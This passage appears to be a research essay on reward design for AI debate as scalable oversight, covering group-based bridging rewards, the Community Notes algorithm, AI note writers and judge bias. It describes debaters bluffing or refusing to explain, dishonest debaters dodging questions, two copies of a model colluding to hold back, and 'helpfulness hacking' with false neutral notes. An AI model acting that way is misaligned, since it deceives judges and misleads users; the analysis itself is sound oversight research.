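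Group 2 can't change the result under Copeland's rule or maximal lotteries, because P beats each rival with group 1's votes alone. With other panels, these rules can be manipulated. Choosing a random judge's favourite gives no judge a reason to lie. Kim and colleagues propose a method that comes close to this. It limits the probability that a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting, and the limit rises with the group's size. Only a group that made up the whole panel could be certain of getting its favourite.

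It is unclear whether judges would try any of this. They would need to know the voting rule and have some idea how the other judges will rank the arguments. A paid annotator who reads a few debates has little reason to bother, but a campaign group with seats on a published jury might try.

Honest rankings can also backfire. Holliday and colleagues looked for such cases in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, where an average of about 17 people ranked four chatbot responses to each of 1,399 prompts. They calculated how Nash learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) would change a model's probabilities for the four responses. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

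In one case, moving a response up one person's ranking lowered its probability under Nash learning from 0.59 to 0.45. Holliday and colleagues prove that this can't happen when everyone gives a complete ranking and the penalty on drift has a weight of at least 1/8. It never happens with DPO, but in another case, adding a person who ranked a response first reduced that response's probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27. An ordinary Borda count can't do this, so DPO is less like Borda than their shared ranking suggests.

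With common settings, moving a response up or down had the wrong effect under Nash learning for about 5% of the prompts where one person's ranking could noticeably change the result. Under DPO, adding a person who ranked a response first or last had the wrong effect for 14–20% of these prompts.

Nash learning also depends on the order in which a model learns from different people. For one prompt, Holliday and colleagues divided the rankings into two batches and calculated the effect of training on one after the other. One order gave almost all the probability to one response, and the reverse order gave it to another. DPO gives the same result in either order. A developer who used Nash learning could therefore end up with a different debater depending on which group's rankings they collected first.

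## Which rewards pay for persuading every group, and do they keep debate a contest?

Borda favours Q over P only if the judges also rank enough weak arguments such as R. A developer who knows each judge's group can instead base the reward directly on every group's acceptance rate. This is a form of bridging, which means ranking or rewarding content by its approval among people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the goal more broadly as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Approval from both sides is one measurable sign of that.

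### Three ways to combine the group rates

The equal-weight group mean is the simple average of the groups' acceptance rates. The lowest group rate depends only on the least persuaded group, and maximising it is called max-min. The geometric mean multiplies the rates and, with two groups, takes the square root. In the table, Q+ is again an argument that does as well as P in group 1 and as well as Q in group 2.

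| Argument | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group mean | Lowest group rate | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pleases the majority) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.308 |
| Q (cross-group) | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.587 |
| R (cautious) | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.521 |
| Q+ | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.763 | 0.575 | 0.739 |

All three rewards rank Q above P. They differ in how far a debater can make up for losing one group by winning more of the other. The group mean equals the expected average vote on the balanced jury, where P overtook Q once it won 23% of group 2. To overtake Q, P would need to win just over 36% of group 2 under the geometric mean and more than 57.5% under the lowest rate.

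The lowest rate has the same flaw as the 10th-percentile reward, because a debater that has found Q gains nothing by improving it to Q+. The geometric mean rewards that improvement and still gives priority to the less persuaded group. An extra percentage point in group 2 raises the reward 9.5 times as much as an extra point in group 1 when the debater starts from P, and almost the same amount when it starts from Q.

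In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) give a reason for each of the last two rules. They generate statements for a group of people, each represented by a language model that assigns probabilities to possible texts. When the group needs a single statement, they search for the text that makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, on the grounds that a consensus statement should be agreeable to everyone. Their search did better by this measure than several alternatives, including the Habermas Machine.

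When the system may pick a statement at random, Blair and Larson choose the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. No coalition then has reason to break away, because even if its members could assign a share of the probability proportional to their number, they could not make one member better off without making another worse off. This guarantee applies to a lottery over many texts and does not extend to a debater that settles on one argument, so the case for the geometric mean in debate rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

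### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, used the lowest group rate with groups whose views were far apart. From April to July 2024 they worked with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own dialogue before all three met in a joint one.

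Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of one another's. A statistical method filled in the missing votes, and the researchers ranked each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. A language model then merged the best statements into polished ones, human experts reviewed these, and the participants voted again. The final list had five statements addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

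The organisers expected unequal numbers from the three groups and did not want to turn people away to balance them. They used rates instead of vote counts, so the largest group could not outvote the others. But they also divided people by age, gender, religiosity and so on, and with many subgroups, a single low estimate, possibly a wrong one, was enough to exclude a good statement. They therefore added statements that did well on a second measure, the one Community Notes uses.

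Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research. The participants were peacebuilders, who are probably more willing to seek agreement than most people in the region, and nobody was arguing against the statements. The result shows that ranking by the lowest rate can find widely accepted text when such text exists, but it is weak evidence about what a debater would write if that rate were its reward.

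### How Community Notes measures approval across a divide

On the social network X, Community Notes lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones the public sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when X was still called Twitter. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

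r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- iₙ, the note intercept, is the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm has no group labels. It infers raters' viewpoints from who agreed with whom on earlier notes, so it needs raters with a track record and drops anyone with fewer than ten ratings. A note becomes public if its intercept is at least 0.40.

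The algorithm fits the formula by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values (regularisation). The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint or slant. Explaining a rating by shared viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality.

Suppose ten people rate a note and all find it helpful. Let their viewpoints be fixed at +1 or −1, their leniency at 0, and μ at 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report for X's full dataset. If five raters come from each side, the note's slant can't explain their agreement, so its intercept is 0.82 and it is published. If all ten come from the same side, the lowest-loss fit explains their agreement mostly by slant, so the intercept is only 0.14 and the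 note isn't published.

The penalty matters much less once many people on both sides have rated a note. If the whole panel of 100 rated the three arguments under the same assumptions, the intercepts would be 0.35 for P, 0.42 for Q and 0.35 for R, and only Q would pass. These values are almost exactly the equal-weight group means minus μ, so strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. For example, a note that won over all of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 would have an intercept of about 0.43 and would also pass.

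The intercept weights the groups equally only if the fit puts viewpoint zero halfway between them, because the intercept reflects the rating expected from someone at zero. Groups at +1 and −1 meet this condition. But the penalty on viewpoints is smaller when the larger group sits closer to zero, and on its own it would place these groups at +0.8 and −1.2. The intercept would then be the ordinary average vote minus μ, which puts P ahead of Q again, by 0.44 to 0.42. The penalty on intercepts also affects where zero falls, so the outcome depends on all the notes in the dataset. A developer who has group labels can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the group mean directly.

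Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, the reduction was 22%. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. But the researchers had used the same survey to select the algorithm, and selecting this way tends to overstate how well the chosen option performs. In a later survey, which included some notes that scored too low for publication, the reduction was 26%, but the researchers did not compare the algorithm with the older rule.

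### From a score to a training reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models on this score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a new note. The system would calculate the note's expected intercept from those simulated ratings and use it as the reward. (A 2026 method for teaching models to recognise promising research from citations and upvotes has the same name, as Turing Post points out.)

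Parts of this design already exist. The Habermas Machine generates a batch of candidate statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and holds a simulated election, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains. Its developers trained the generating model on statements that participants had rated highly. *Supernotes* (2024) reports that AI-written notes combining information from several existing notes scored higher with the Community Notes algorithm than the best of the originals.

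The nearest field trial is by Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. From November 2025 to January 2026 their AI writer published 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The analysis covered 108,169 ratings. One of their statistical models implies these average ratings, with "somewhat helpful" counted as half:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
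|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Every group rated the AI notes higher, but by very different amounts. The mean rate across the three groups rose by about seven points, while the lowest rate rose by only one. The result is much less impressive for a developer who cares about the least persuaded group than for one who cares about the mean.

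Only 13% of AI notes became public, compared with 18% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this at least partly to timing. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes collected fewer ratings, and the penalty on intercepts pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

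The AI writer followed prompts, including one that asked for sources from across the political spectrum, and the researchers did not train it on the score. However, X does select among AI writers. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its success rate. Operators therefore have a reason to adjust their bots until the notes pass, which puts some of the same pressure on the writing as training would. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes. No published trial appears to have used the intercept itself as a reward.

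Approval across groups may also be much harder to win for a debater than for a note. Someone can find a note helpful and still agree with the post, but a judge who votes for allowing assisted dying has to side with the debater on the question itself.

### What should the opponent earn?

No opponent was rewarded when the peacebuilders' statements or the notes failed. In debate, the opponent's job is to expose weak arguments, so its reward matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of groups 1 and 2 that side with the debater. If every judge has to pick a side, the opponent wins shares of 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂.

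The obvious way to keep the game constant-sum is to pay the debater its lowest group rate and give the opponent the remainder:

1 − min(p₁, p₂) = max(1 − p₁, 1 − p₂)

The opponent's reward is its highest group rate. The debater has to persuade both groups, while the opponent needs only one.

Suppose the debater argues Q and the opponent can choose between two replies. A balanced reply would leave each group evenly split. A divisive reply would reduce the debater's support to 30% in group 2 but raise it to 80% in group 1. The divisive reply is worse for the opponent overall, because the opponent's mean support across the groups would be 45% instead of 50%. Yet it would give the opponent a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the balanced reply.

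A developer might accept this if only the debater's argument is kept after training, because an opponent that looks for the least persuaded group is then a useful critic. But in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, both debaters were the same model with different instructions. With this reward, that model would learn to persuade everyone in one role and to divide the judges in the other.

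Giving each side a reward equal to its lowest rate across the two groups treats the sides equally but weakens the contest. The debater gets min(p₁, p₂) and the opponent gets 1 − max(p₁, p₂). These add up to 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, so both can gain if the groups vote more alike. The next table gives the debater's reward followed by the opponent's.

| Reward | P | Q | R | Q+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate; opponent gets the remainder | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.575 / 0.425 | 0.517 / 0.483 | 0.575 / 0.425 |
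| Each side gets its own lowest rate | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.575 / 0.40 | 0.517 / 0.475 | 0.575 / 0.05 |
| Own lowest rate minus the rival's | 0.05 / −0.05 | 0.175 / −0.175 | 0.042 / −0.042 | 0.525 / −0.525 |
| Double majority | 0 / 0 | 0.075 / −0.075 | 0.017 / −0.017 | 0.075 / −0.075 |

In the second row, the debater earns 0.575 for both Q and Q+, so it gains nothing by pressing its advantage in group 1. The opponent earns 0.40 against Q but only 0.05 against Q+, so it does much better when the debater holds back. Two copies of one model could therefore learn to hold back for each other's benefit.

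Subtracting the rival's lowest rate from one's own makes the game zero-sum again, and both sides now follow the same formula. With two groups, however, the priority for the less persuaded group disappears:

min(p₁, p₂) − (1 − max(p₁, p₂)) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

With two groups, adding the smaller rate to the larger gives the sum of both rates, which makes the reward the equal-weight group mean, doubled and shifted so that an even split scores 0. A debater can again make up for a point lost in group 2 by gaining a point in group 1. With three or more groups, the formula adds only the highest and lowest rates, so the groups in between don't affect the reward.

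Products do no better. The debater's product minus the opponent's is

p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1,

the same quantity once more. Taking square roots first, to compare geometric means, actually helps divisive arguments. The difference between the two geometric means equals p₁ + p₂ − 1 divided by their sum, and that sum is 1 when the groups vote alike but smaller when they split. For P it is 0.52, which nearly doubles P's reward from 0.05 to 0.096. If P won 99% of group 1 instead of 95%, it would earn 0.22 and overtake Q, which stays at 0.175.

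Subtraction keeps failing because no zero-sum reward can discourage polarisation as such if it applies the same formula to both debaters and treats the two groups as interchangeable. Any penalty for one debater is an equal gain for the other. Suppose one debater wins 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 2. The opponent then wins 5% of group 1 and 95% of group 2. Since the groups are interchangeable, both debaters must receive the same reward, and since their rewards add up to zero, each receives 0. They would also receive 0 if each group split evenly.

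If extra votes never reduce the reward, P's reward also can't be less than 0, because P does five points better in group 2 than the debater in that example.

### A reward for winning both groups

A double-majority reward reaches that limit. A debater earns something only if it wins more than half of every group, and the amount is its margin above one half in the group where it did worst:

max(0, min(p₁, p₂) − ½) − max(0, ½ − max(p₁, p₂))

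The second term is the opponent's margin when the opponent wins both groups. Swapping the debaters flips the reward's sign, so the game stays zero-sum. P earns 0, Q earns 0.075 and R earns 0.017. An opponent who wins only one group no longer gets a positive reward, but still avoids a loss. Against Q, the divisive reply and the balanced reply both raise the opponent's reward from −0.075 to 0.

When debaters pick their own side, the reward also removes the incentive to pick the popular one, which existed under the average vote. If all of group 1 favours allowing assisted dying, all of group 2 opposes it, and everyone votes as they lean, a debater earns 0 on either side. The group mean removes this incentive too, as does any reward that meets the conditions above.

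Q and Q+ tie, as they did under the lowest rate. Using the geometric mean of the two margins instead of the smaller margin would break the tie. Q would then earn 0.087 and Q+ 0.184, while P would still earn 0.

A more serious weakness is that the reward is 0 whenever the groups split. A debater that starts with P and finds a version that raises its support in group 2 from 10% to 40% has made progress, but it still earns 0. If all its attempts at a turn fall in this range, they all earn 0 and the debater learns nothing from them. On the most divisive questions, the debater might never find an argument that wins both groups, so it might never start to learn.

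Adding a small share of the group mean would help. With one tenth of p₁ + p₂ − 1 added, P earns 0.005, R 0.021 and Q 0.093. The game remains zero-sum, and the improved version of P now earns more than the original. Within the silent range, though, the added term rewards a percentage point gained in group 1 as much as one gained in group 2. A debater may therefore go from 95% to 99% of group 1 if that is easier than going from 10% to 15% of group 2. Nobody has tested whether such a mixture would lead debaters out of that range.

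### Minimums from small panels

Estimating each group's rate from only a few judges distorts any reward based on the minimum rate. The smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be the one that came out low by chance, so the minimum is too low on average.

Suppose four judges from each group read each argument. Q's true lowest rate is 0.575, but its estimate would average 0.45 over many panels. P's estimate would still average 0.10, because group 2 nearly always gives the lower rate. The estimate is therefore biased against arguments that appeal similarly to both groups, which are the ones the reward is supposed to favour. An argument that wins 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 has a lower true lowest rate than Q, but its estimate would average 0.50 on these panels, so it would beat Q.

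Adding judges reduces the problem slowly. With 100 from each group, Q would still average 0.56. Having more groups makes the problem worse, as Konya and colleagues found with their subgroups. If ten groups each accepted an argument at a rate of 60%, and four judges represented each group, the lowest observed rate would average 0.23.

The double-majority reward has a related bias. On panels with four judges from each group, Q would average 0.045 instead of 0.075. The lopsided argument should earn 0, but it would average 0.09, because a lucky sample in group 2 earns a reward and an unlucky one carries no penalty. About three quarters of Q's panels would also give a reward of exactly 0.

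The group mean doesn't have this bias. The product of the two rates doesn't either, provided the judges from each group are drawn separately at random. The product also ranks arguments in the same order as the geometric mean. Developers with small panels could use the product, or they could predict the rates with a model trained on many verdicts, though that model would add its own errors. But the product is only a reward for one side, and subtracting the opponent's product gives a reward equivalent to the group mean.

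### Should a group have a veto?

A minimum or a double majority gives each group a veto over the reward. That protects group 2 from a debater that gives up on persuading its 40 judges, but it also protects a group that has no good reason for its position. A panel in 1850 that included slaveholders as one of its groups would have given no reward for the plain case for abolition.

The double-majority reward partly answers this objection, because it would have given no reward for defending slavery either. A veto blocks both sides equally and leaves the question open. But whoever has the veto still influences which arguments are worth making. A debater would have learned that moderate proposals, such as compensating the slaveholders, earn more reward than the plain case for abolition.

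The rules also differ in how they treat a group that won't be persuaded. Suppose no argument wins more than 5% of group 2. Under the lowest rate, the debater earns at most 0.05 and learns nothing from improving its support in group 1. Under the geometric mean, if group 2's rate stays constant and above zero, it only multiplies the reward by a constant. GRPO cancels that constant when it divides by the standard deviation, so the debater trains as if only group 1 had voted. A stubborn group therefore loses its influence under the geometric mean instead of halting the training, which gives judges some reason to stay open to persuasion.

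Judges may also use a veto in bad faith. In simulations of the Community Notes algorithm, Truong and colleagues found that 5–20% of raters could block nearly all the notes they targeted by deliberately marking down good ones. Even with honest raters, typically more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished. To defend against bad raters, the algorithm removes those whose early ratings match a note's eventual status less than 66% of the time. In the original dataset, this filter and a similar one for people who write poor notes together removed about half of all raters. On a panel about assisted dying, a rule like this could remove sincere dissenters along with saboteurs.

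Rewards for broad approval may also produce bland writing. Li, De and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted intercept would settle on a safe, inoffensive style, and they suggest also rewarding novelty. Ovadya and Thorburn write that bridging aims to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it or make people alike. A reward designed with that aim could still make writing bland.

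In the example, every rule in this family ranks Q above the cautious R, so none rewards blandness when something better is available. But the debater may not find anything better. Moving from P to R raises the lowest rate by 0.417, while moving from R to Q adds only 0.058. A debater that finds R first therefore gains little by continuing to search, particularly when small panels make the difference hard to detect. A contest may help, because an opponent that earns more when R fails has reason to point out how little R defends. The opponent has less reason to do so if each side earns its own lowest rate, since both then benefit from a debate that leaves the groups evenly divided.

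Li and Bakker's trial gives mixed evidence on style. Among critical ratings, 15.4% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for the human notes. But 36.6% called the AI notes unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for the human ones, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI notes were also longer and cited more sources, so they weren't bland in the sense of saying little, but the AI had not been trained to maximise approval.

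Broad agreement can also be wrong. Li and colleagues describe one such risk, "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write false notes that sound neutral and that people on all sides find helpful. DiResta (2026), who built an AI note writer to correct election rumours, also warns in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that consensus has limits. A correction can't become public without approval from raters with diverse perspectives, some of whom may believe the rumour.

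The best reply is that people who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than a majority from one side. The *Birdwatch* surveys support this for factual claims, where researchers could check whether the notes made readers less likely to believe misleading posts. In the assisted dying debate, they could check a claim about safeguards in the same way, but not the conclusion that the law should change. If both groups overestimate how well the safeguards work, a version of Q that exaggerates their effectiveness would persuade more people in both groups, and every reward based on acceptance rates would rise.

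## Should the reward count a judge's final verdict or the change in the judge's mind?

An acceptance rate counts every judge who sides with the debater after reading the argument, including those who already agreed. A developer could instead reward movement, the change in a judge's position since before the debate, or argument quality, the judge's opinion of who argued better. These measures can favor different debaters. For example, a judge who supports assisted dying may think its opponent argued better and become less sure of their own view, but still vote to allow it.

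Voters on the website debate.org gave their stance before and after reading a debate and also scored the two debaters. Durmus and Cardie studied 67,315 of the site's debates in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2019). Their other paper on the site, *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating* (2019), lists the points: three for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for conduct and for spelling and grammar. The site declared the debater with more points the winner. Durmus and Cardie also tried counting the debater who changed more voters' minds as the winner.

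### Does an honest vote reward good arguments?

The obvious approach is to have judges vote for whichever side now seems right, but debate researchers disagree about how much a debater can learn from such votes. However good an argument is, it doesn't affect the vote unless it changes which side the judge favors. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, the verdicts mostly reflect what the judges already thought. Catching the opponent in a lie may not win the vote either, because a lie by one side is little evidence that the other side is right.

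The problem returns late in training. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a list of numbers that is too long for the judge to add up. Ideally they would split the sum into halves, then quarters, until the disputed part was small enough to check. But if the judge has learned that the first speaker is usually right, that debater can state its total and refuse to explain, since any detail would only give the opponent something to attack.

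Stricter scoring rules have their own flaws. If an unanswered claim counts as true, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If the first debater to say something false loses, the safest strategy is to say very little.

One reply is to have the judge assume that a debater could have defended any unchallenged claim in a slightly shorter debate. If the opponent challenges a claim, the rest of the debate is about that claim alone. Under these rules, a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none, and a debater who bluffs risks a challenge. *Writeup*, a progress report on debate experiments at OpenAI, describes rules of this kind. In earlier free-form debates, dishonest debaters had dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. Under the new rules, the debaters chose one claim to pursue in the next round, and whoever won the final, very narrow round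 won the debate.

This should work best when the narrow claims are easy to check. A dispute about assisted dying might narrow to whether doctors in one country reported every case, which both groups of judges could reach the same answer on. If it narrowed instead to whether people have the right to end their own lives, which is just as possible, the panel would split much as before.

Another reply is to keep the honest vote and change the set-up. If the questions are yes-or-no and the developer assigns the sides, the judge can't guess who is right from who spoke first. Judges can also state a probability instead of a verdict. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a reward based on the judge's confidence. A judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that debater a small positive reward and the other a small negative one.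 An argument that lowers a judge's confidence in the other side from 90% to 70% would then raise the debater's reward, even though the verdict stays the same.

### When the starting point changes the result

The simplest movement reward is the share of judges who side with the debater after the debate minus the share who did so before. When the question and the debater's side are fixed, the subtraction doesn't change what the debater learns. If 52 of the 100 judges supported assisted dying at the start, the rewards for P, Q and R fall from 0.61, 0.59 and 0.52 to 0.09, 0.07 and 0, but the gaps between them don't change. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so every advantage stays the same.

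Subtracting a panel's starting share can still help if different small panels read the two arguments. A panel of eight that happens to include six judges from group 1 will probably support assisted dying more than usual both before and after the debate, and subtraction removes some of that extra support. This works only if judges' views are fairly stable. If their answers before and after were unrelated, subtraction would raise the standard error from about 0.17 to about 0.25.

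The starting point matters much more when debaters choose what to defend. Suppose a debater can pick one of two proposals, and judges accept or reject each one separately. The first would allow assisted dying for people with a terminal illness, and the debater would raise its support from 59% to 61%. The second would extend it to people with other incurable conditions, and the debater would raise its support from 43% to 59%. A reward based on final votes is higher for the first proposal (0.61 against 0.59), but a reward based on the change in votes is higher for the second (0.16 against 0.02).

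A movement reward also removes the gain from picking the side the judges already hold. Existing models often picked that side when a prompt described the judge. If every judge votes as they leaned before the debate, both debaters earn 0. The game is also zero-sum without further adjustment, because a judge who moves towards one debater moves away from the other.

### Movement within each group

One way to reward cross-group persuasion is to take the lowest movement in any group. This subtracts a different starting share from each group before comparing them, which can change the ranking. In the table, 4 of the 40 judges in group 2 support assisted dying at the start, and 4 vote for it after reading P. In group 1, either 30 or 48 of the 60 judges support it at the start.

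| Argument | All judges (30 early supporters) | Lowest group (30) | All judges (48 early supporters) | Lowest group (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (pleases the majority) | +0.27 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Q (cross-group) | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| R (cautious) | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.28 |

When the reward is the lowest movement in any group, Q scores highest only if fewer than 36 judges in group 1 began as supporters. If 48 did, arguing Q leaves group 1 with 12 fewer supporters, which scores worse than P's gain of zero in group 2. This reward therefore protects whichever group is losing supporters, which may be the group that agreed with the debater from the start. The lowest final rate is a better choice for a developer who wants to protect group 2.

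Counting only the judges who began opposed gives more weight to the group with more opposed judges, even if the developer has no group labels. With 48 early supporters in group 1, the opposed judges are 12 from group 1 and 36 from group 2, so group 2 gets three quarters of the weight. P converts 9 of these 48 judges if none of its early supporters desert it. Q converts 19, all from group 2, if its only changes in group 1 are 12 desertions. This rule doesn't penalize the debater for those desertions, which are judges the opponent converted. Subtracting them gives the net movement again, where P leads by 9 to 7. The ranking of P and Q also depends on the number of early supporters. With 30 in group 1 and no desertions, P would convert 27 judges and Q 25.

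### Can judges rate an argument fairly if they reject its conclusion?

The evidence suggests that judges struggle to separate the quality of an argument from their own views. If they could, a developer could ask group 2 which debater argued better and largely ignore its views on assisted dying.

Durmus and Cardie picked debates between a liberal and a conservative or between an atheist and a Christian, and kept voters who belonged to either debater's camp. They tried to predict each voter's choice, first from how well the voter's beliefs matched each debater's and then from the language of the debate. For the political camps they predicted who got more points, and for the religious camps, who had won over the voters who changed their stance.

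| Prediction | Debates | Always guessing the commoner side | Shared beliefs | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points | Politics | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| More points | All topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% |
| Changed the voter's mind | Religion | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Changed the voter's mind | All topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Shared beliefs had a built-in advantage over language in this comparison. A prediction from language is the same for every voter in a debate, so in the political debates it could not have been right more than 75.4% of the time. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, and some may have rewarded an ally regardless of the argument. Even so, beliefs predicted the points far better than they predicted changes of mind, which suggests that changes of mind may be the cleaner signal. The comparison between points and changes of mind is loose because the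 two outcomes involved different camps and different voters.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then rated one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Half the arguments were good ones from the public debate. The rest either contradicted themselves halfway through or relied on endorsement by a well-known person or organisation. Good arguments scored 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones and 1.45 above the appeals to authority. Going from one end of the belief scale to the other changed the rating by 1.95 points.

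*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three related experiments that Deans-Browne and Singmann published in *Cognition*. In the first, people's beliefs affected their ratings of arguments roughly three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. The second showed the same pattern whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments, so asking for a starting position doesn't seem to create the bias. The third included inconsistent arguments for opposite conclusions, built from essentially the same sentences in a different order. Participants preferred the version whose conclusion matched their own political leaning.

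Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that belief changed how much people valued a better argument. If so, the effect of belief should largely cancel out when one judge compares two arguments for the same conclusion, but it does not cancel out when the judge compares a debater with its opponent. The averages imply that a fully committed judge would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. Belief could still affect even the comparison of P with Q, because group 2 rejects both the conclusion and the right that P starts from.

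A judge who rates an argument lower because they disbelieve its conclusion may be reasoning well. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) again found a larger effect for belief (1.2 points) than for quality (0.68), but notes that a Bayesian reasoner would also let prior beliefs affect the rating. Judges who oppose a conclusion may also notice flaws that a panel of supporters would miss. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and search harder for ways to refute them.

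AI judges seem to have an extreme form of this bias. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models rated a bare assertion that matched their training 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness and a well-made argument against it 1 or 2, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A developer who replaced verdicts with such a judge's quality ratings would still be rewarding debaters mostly for agreeing with the judge.

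### Ceilings, noise and false starting points

Rewarding movement also has a drawback, because it favors proposals that start with less support and so have more room to gain. A proposal that starts with 59% support can gain at most 41 points, while one that starts at 43% can gain 57. Dividing each gain by the room available corrects for this, and gives the two proposals scores of 5% and 28%. But it also magnifies small changes when support is already close to 100%. Going from 95 supporters to 97 out of 100 judges would count as 40% of the room, and two judges can easily change their answers by chance.

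Familiar arguments may also fail to change anyone's mind. *Reasoning about climate change* found that extra time to think had no significant effect on how people judged arguments for climate action. It gives as one possible explanation that most participants already knew those arguments and had made up their minds. Many judges will have heard the main arguments about assisted dying too. An argument that persuaded them years ago earns nothing under a movement reward, so debaters would learn to prefer novel arguments to familiar ones that may be better.

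Counting only the judges who were opposed at first creates a further error, regression to the mean. Suppose 100 judges are torn, and each supports assisted dying 59% of the times they are asked. If a developer asks them all twice with no debate in between, about 41 oppose it the first time, and about 24 of those support it the second time. The debater would get credit for those 24 switches. About as many judges switch the other way, so the net change averages 0. A developer who wants to count converts could ask a comparison group twice without showing it a debate, and subtract that group's conversion rate.

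Judges can also lie about their starting positions. If the side is fixed and judges answer before they see P or Q, a false answer lowers both average-vote movements equally and doesn't change their ranking. But when there is a choice of proposals, a supporter can pretend to be opposed and then pretend to be persuaded. Fifteen such judges out of 100 would raise the first proposal's movement from 0.02 to 0.17, which is enough to overtake the second. Estimating starting positions from past verdicts would make this harder but would introduce prediction errors.

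### Paying for persuasion towards worse views

A change of mind is no evidence that the new view is better. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible common-sense answers were. Ratings rose when people read a language model's argument for an answer and fell when they read one against it. Debates can also mislead AI judges. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, reading debates lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

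A movement reward can favour the worse side. Suppose 95% of judges think it wrong for a doctor to prescribe a useless drug for profit. A debater who defends the doctor and raises support from 5% to 15% earns 0.10. A debater who argues against the doctor can't earn more than 0.05, even by convincing everyone. If debaters choose their sides, they will learn to attack widely held moral views, because those leave the most judges to convert.

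The same incentive would sometimes do good. On a panel of slaveholders in 1850, an abolitionist who converted one judge in ten would have been rewarded for changing minds but would have earned little from the final votes. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell from the votes which of these cases a debate resembles. Assigning sides at random is safer, because it stops debaters from seeking out sound views to overturn. But with random sides, rewarding movement on a fixed question trains the debater exactly as rewarding the average vote does, and P still beats Q.

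## Do panels judge debates better than a single judge?

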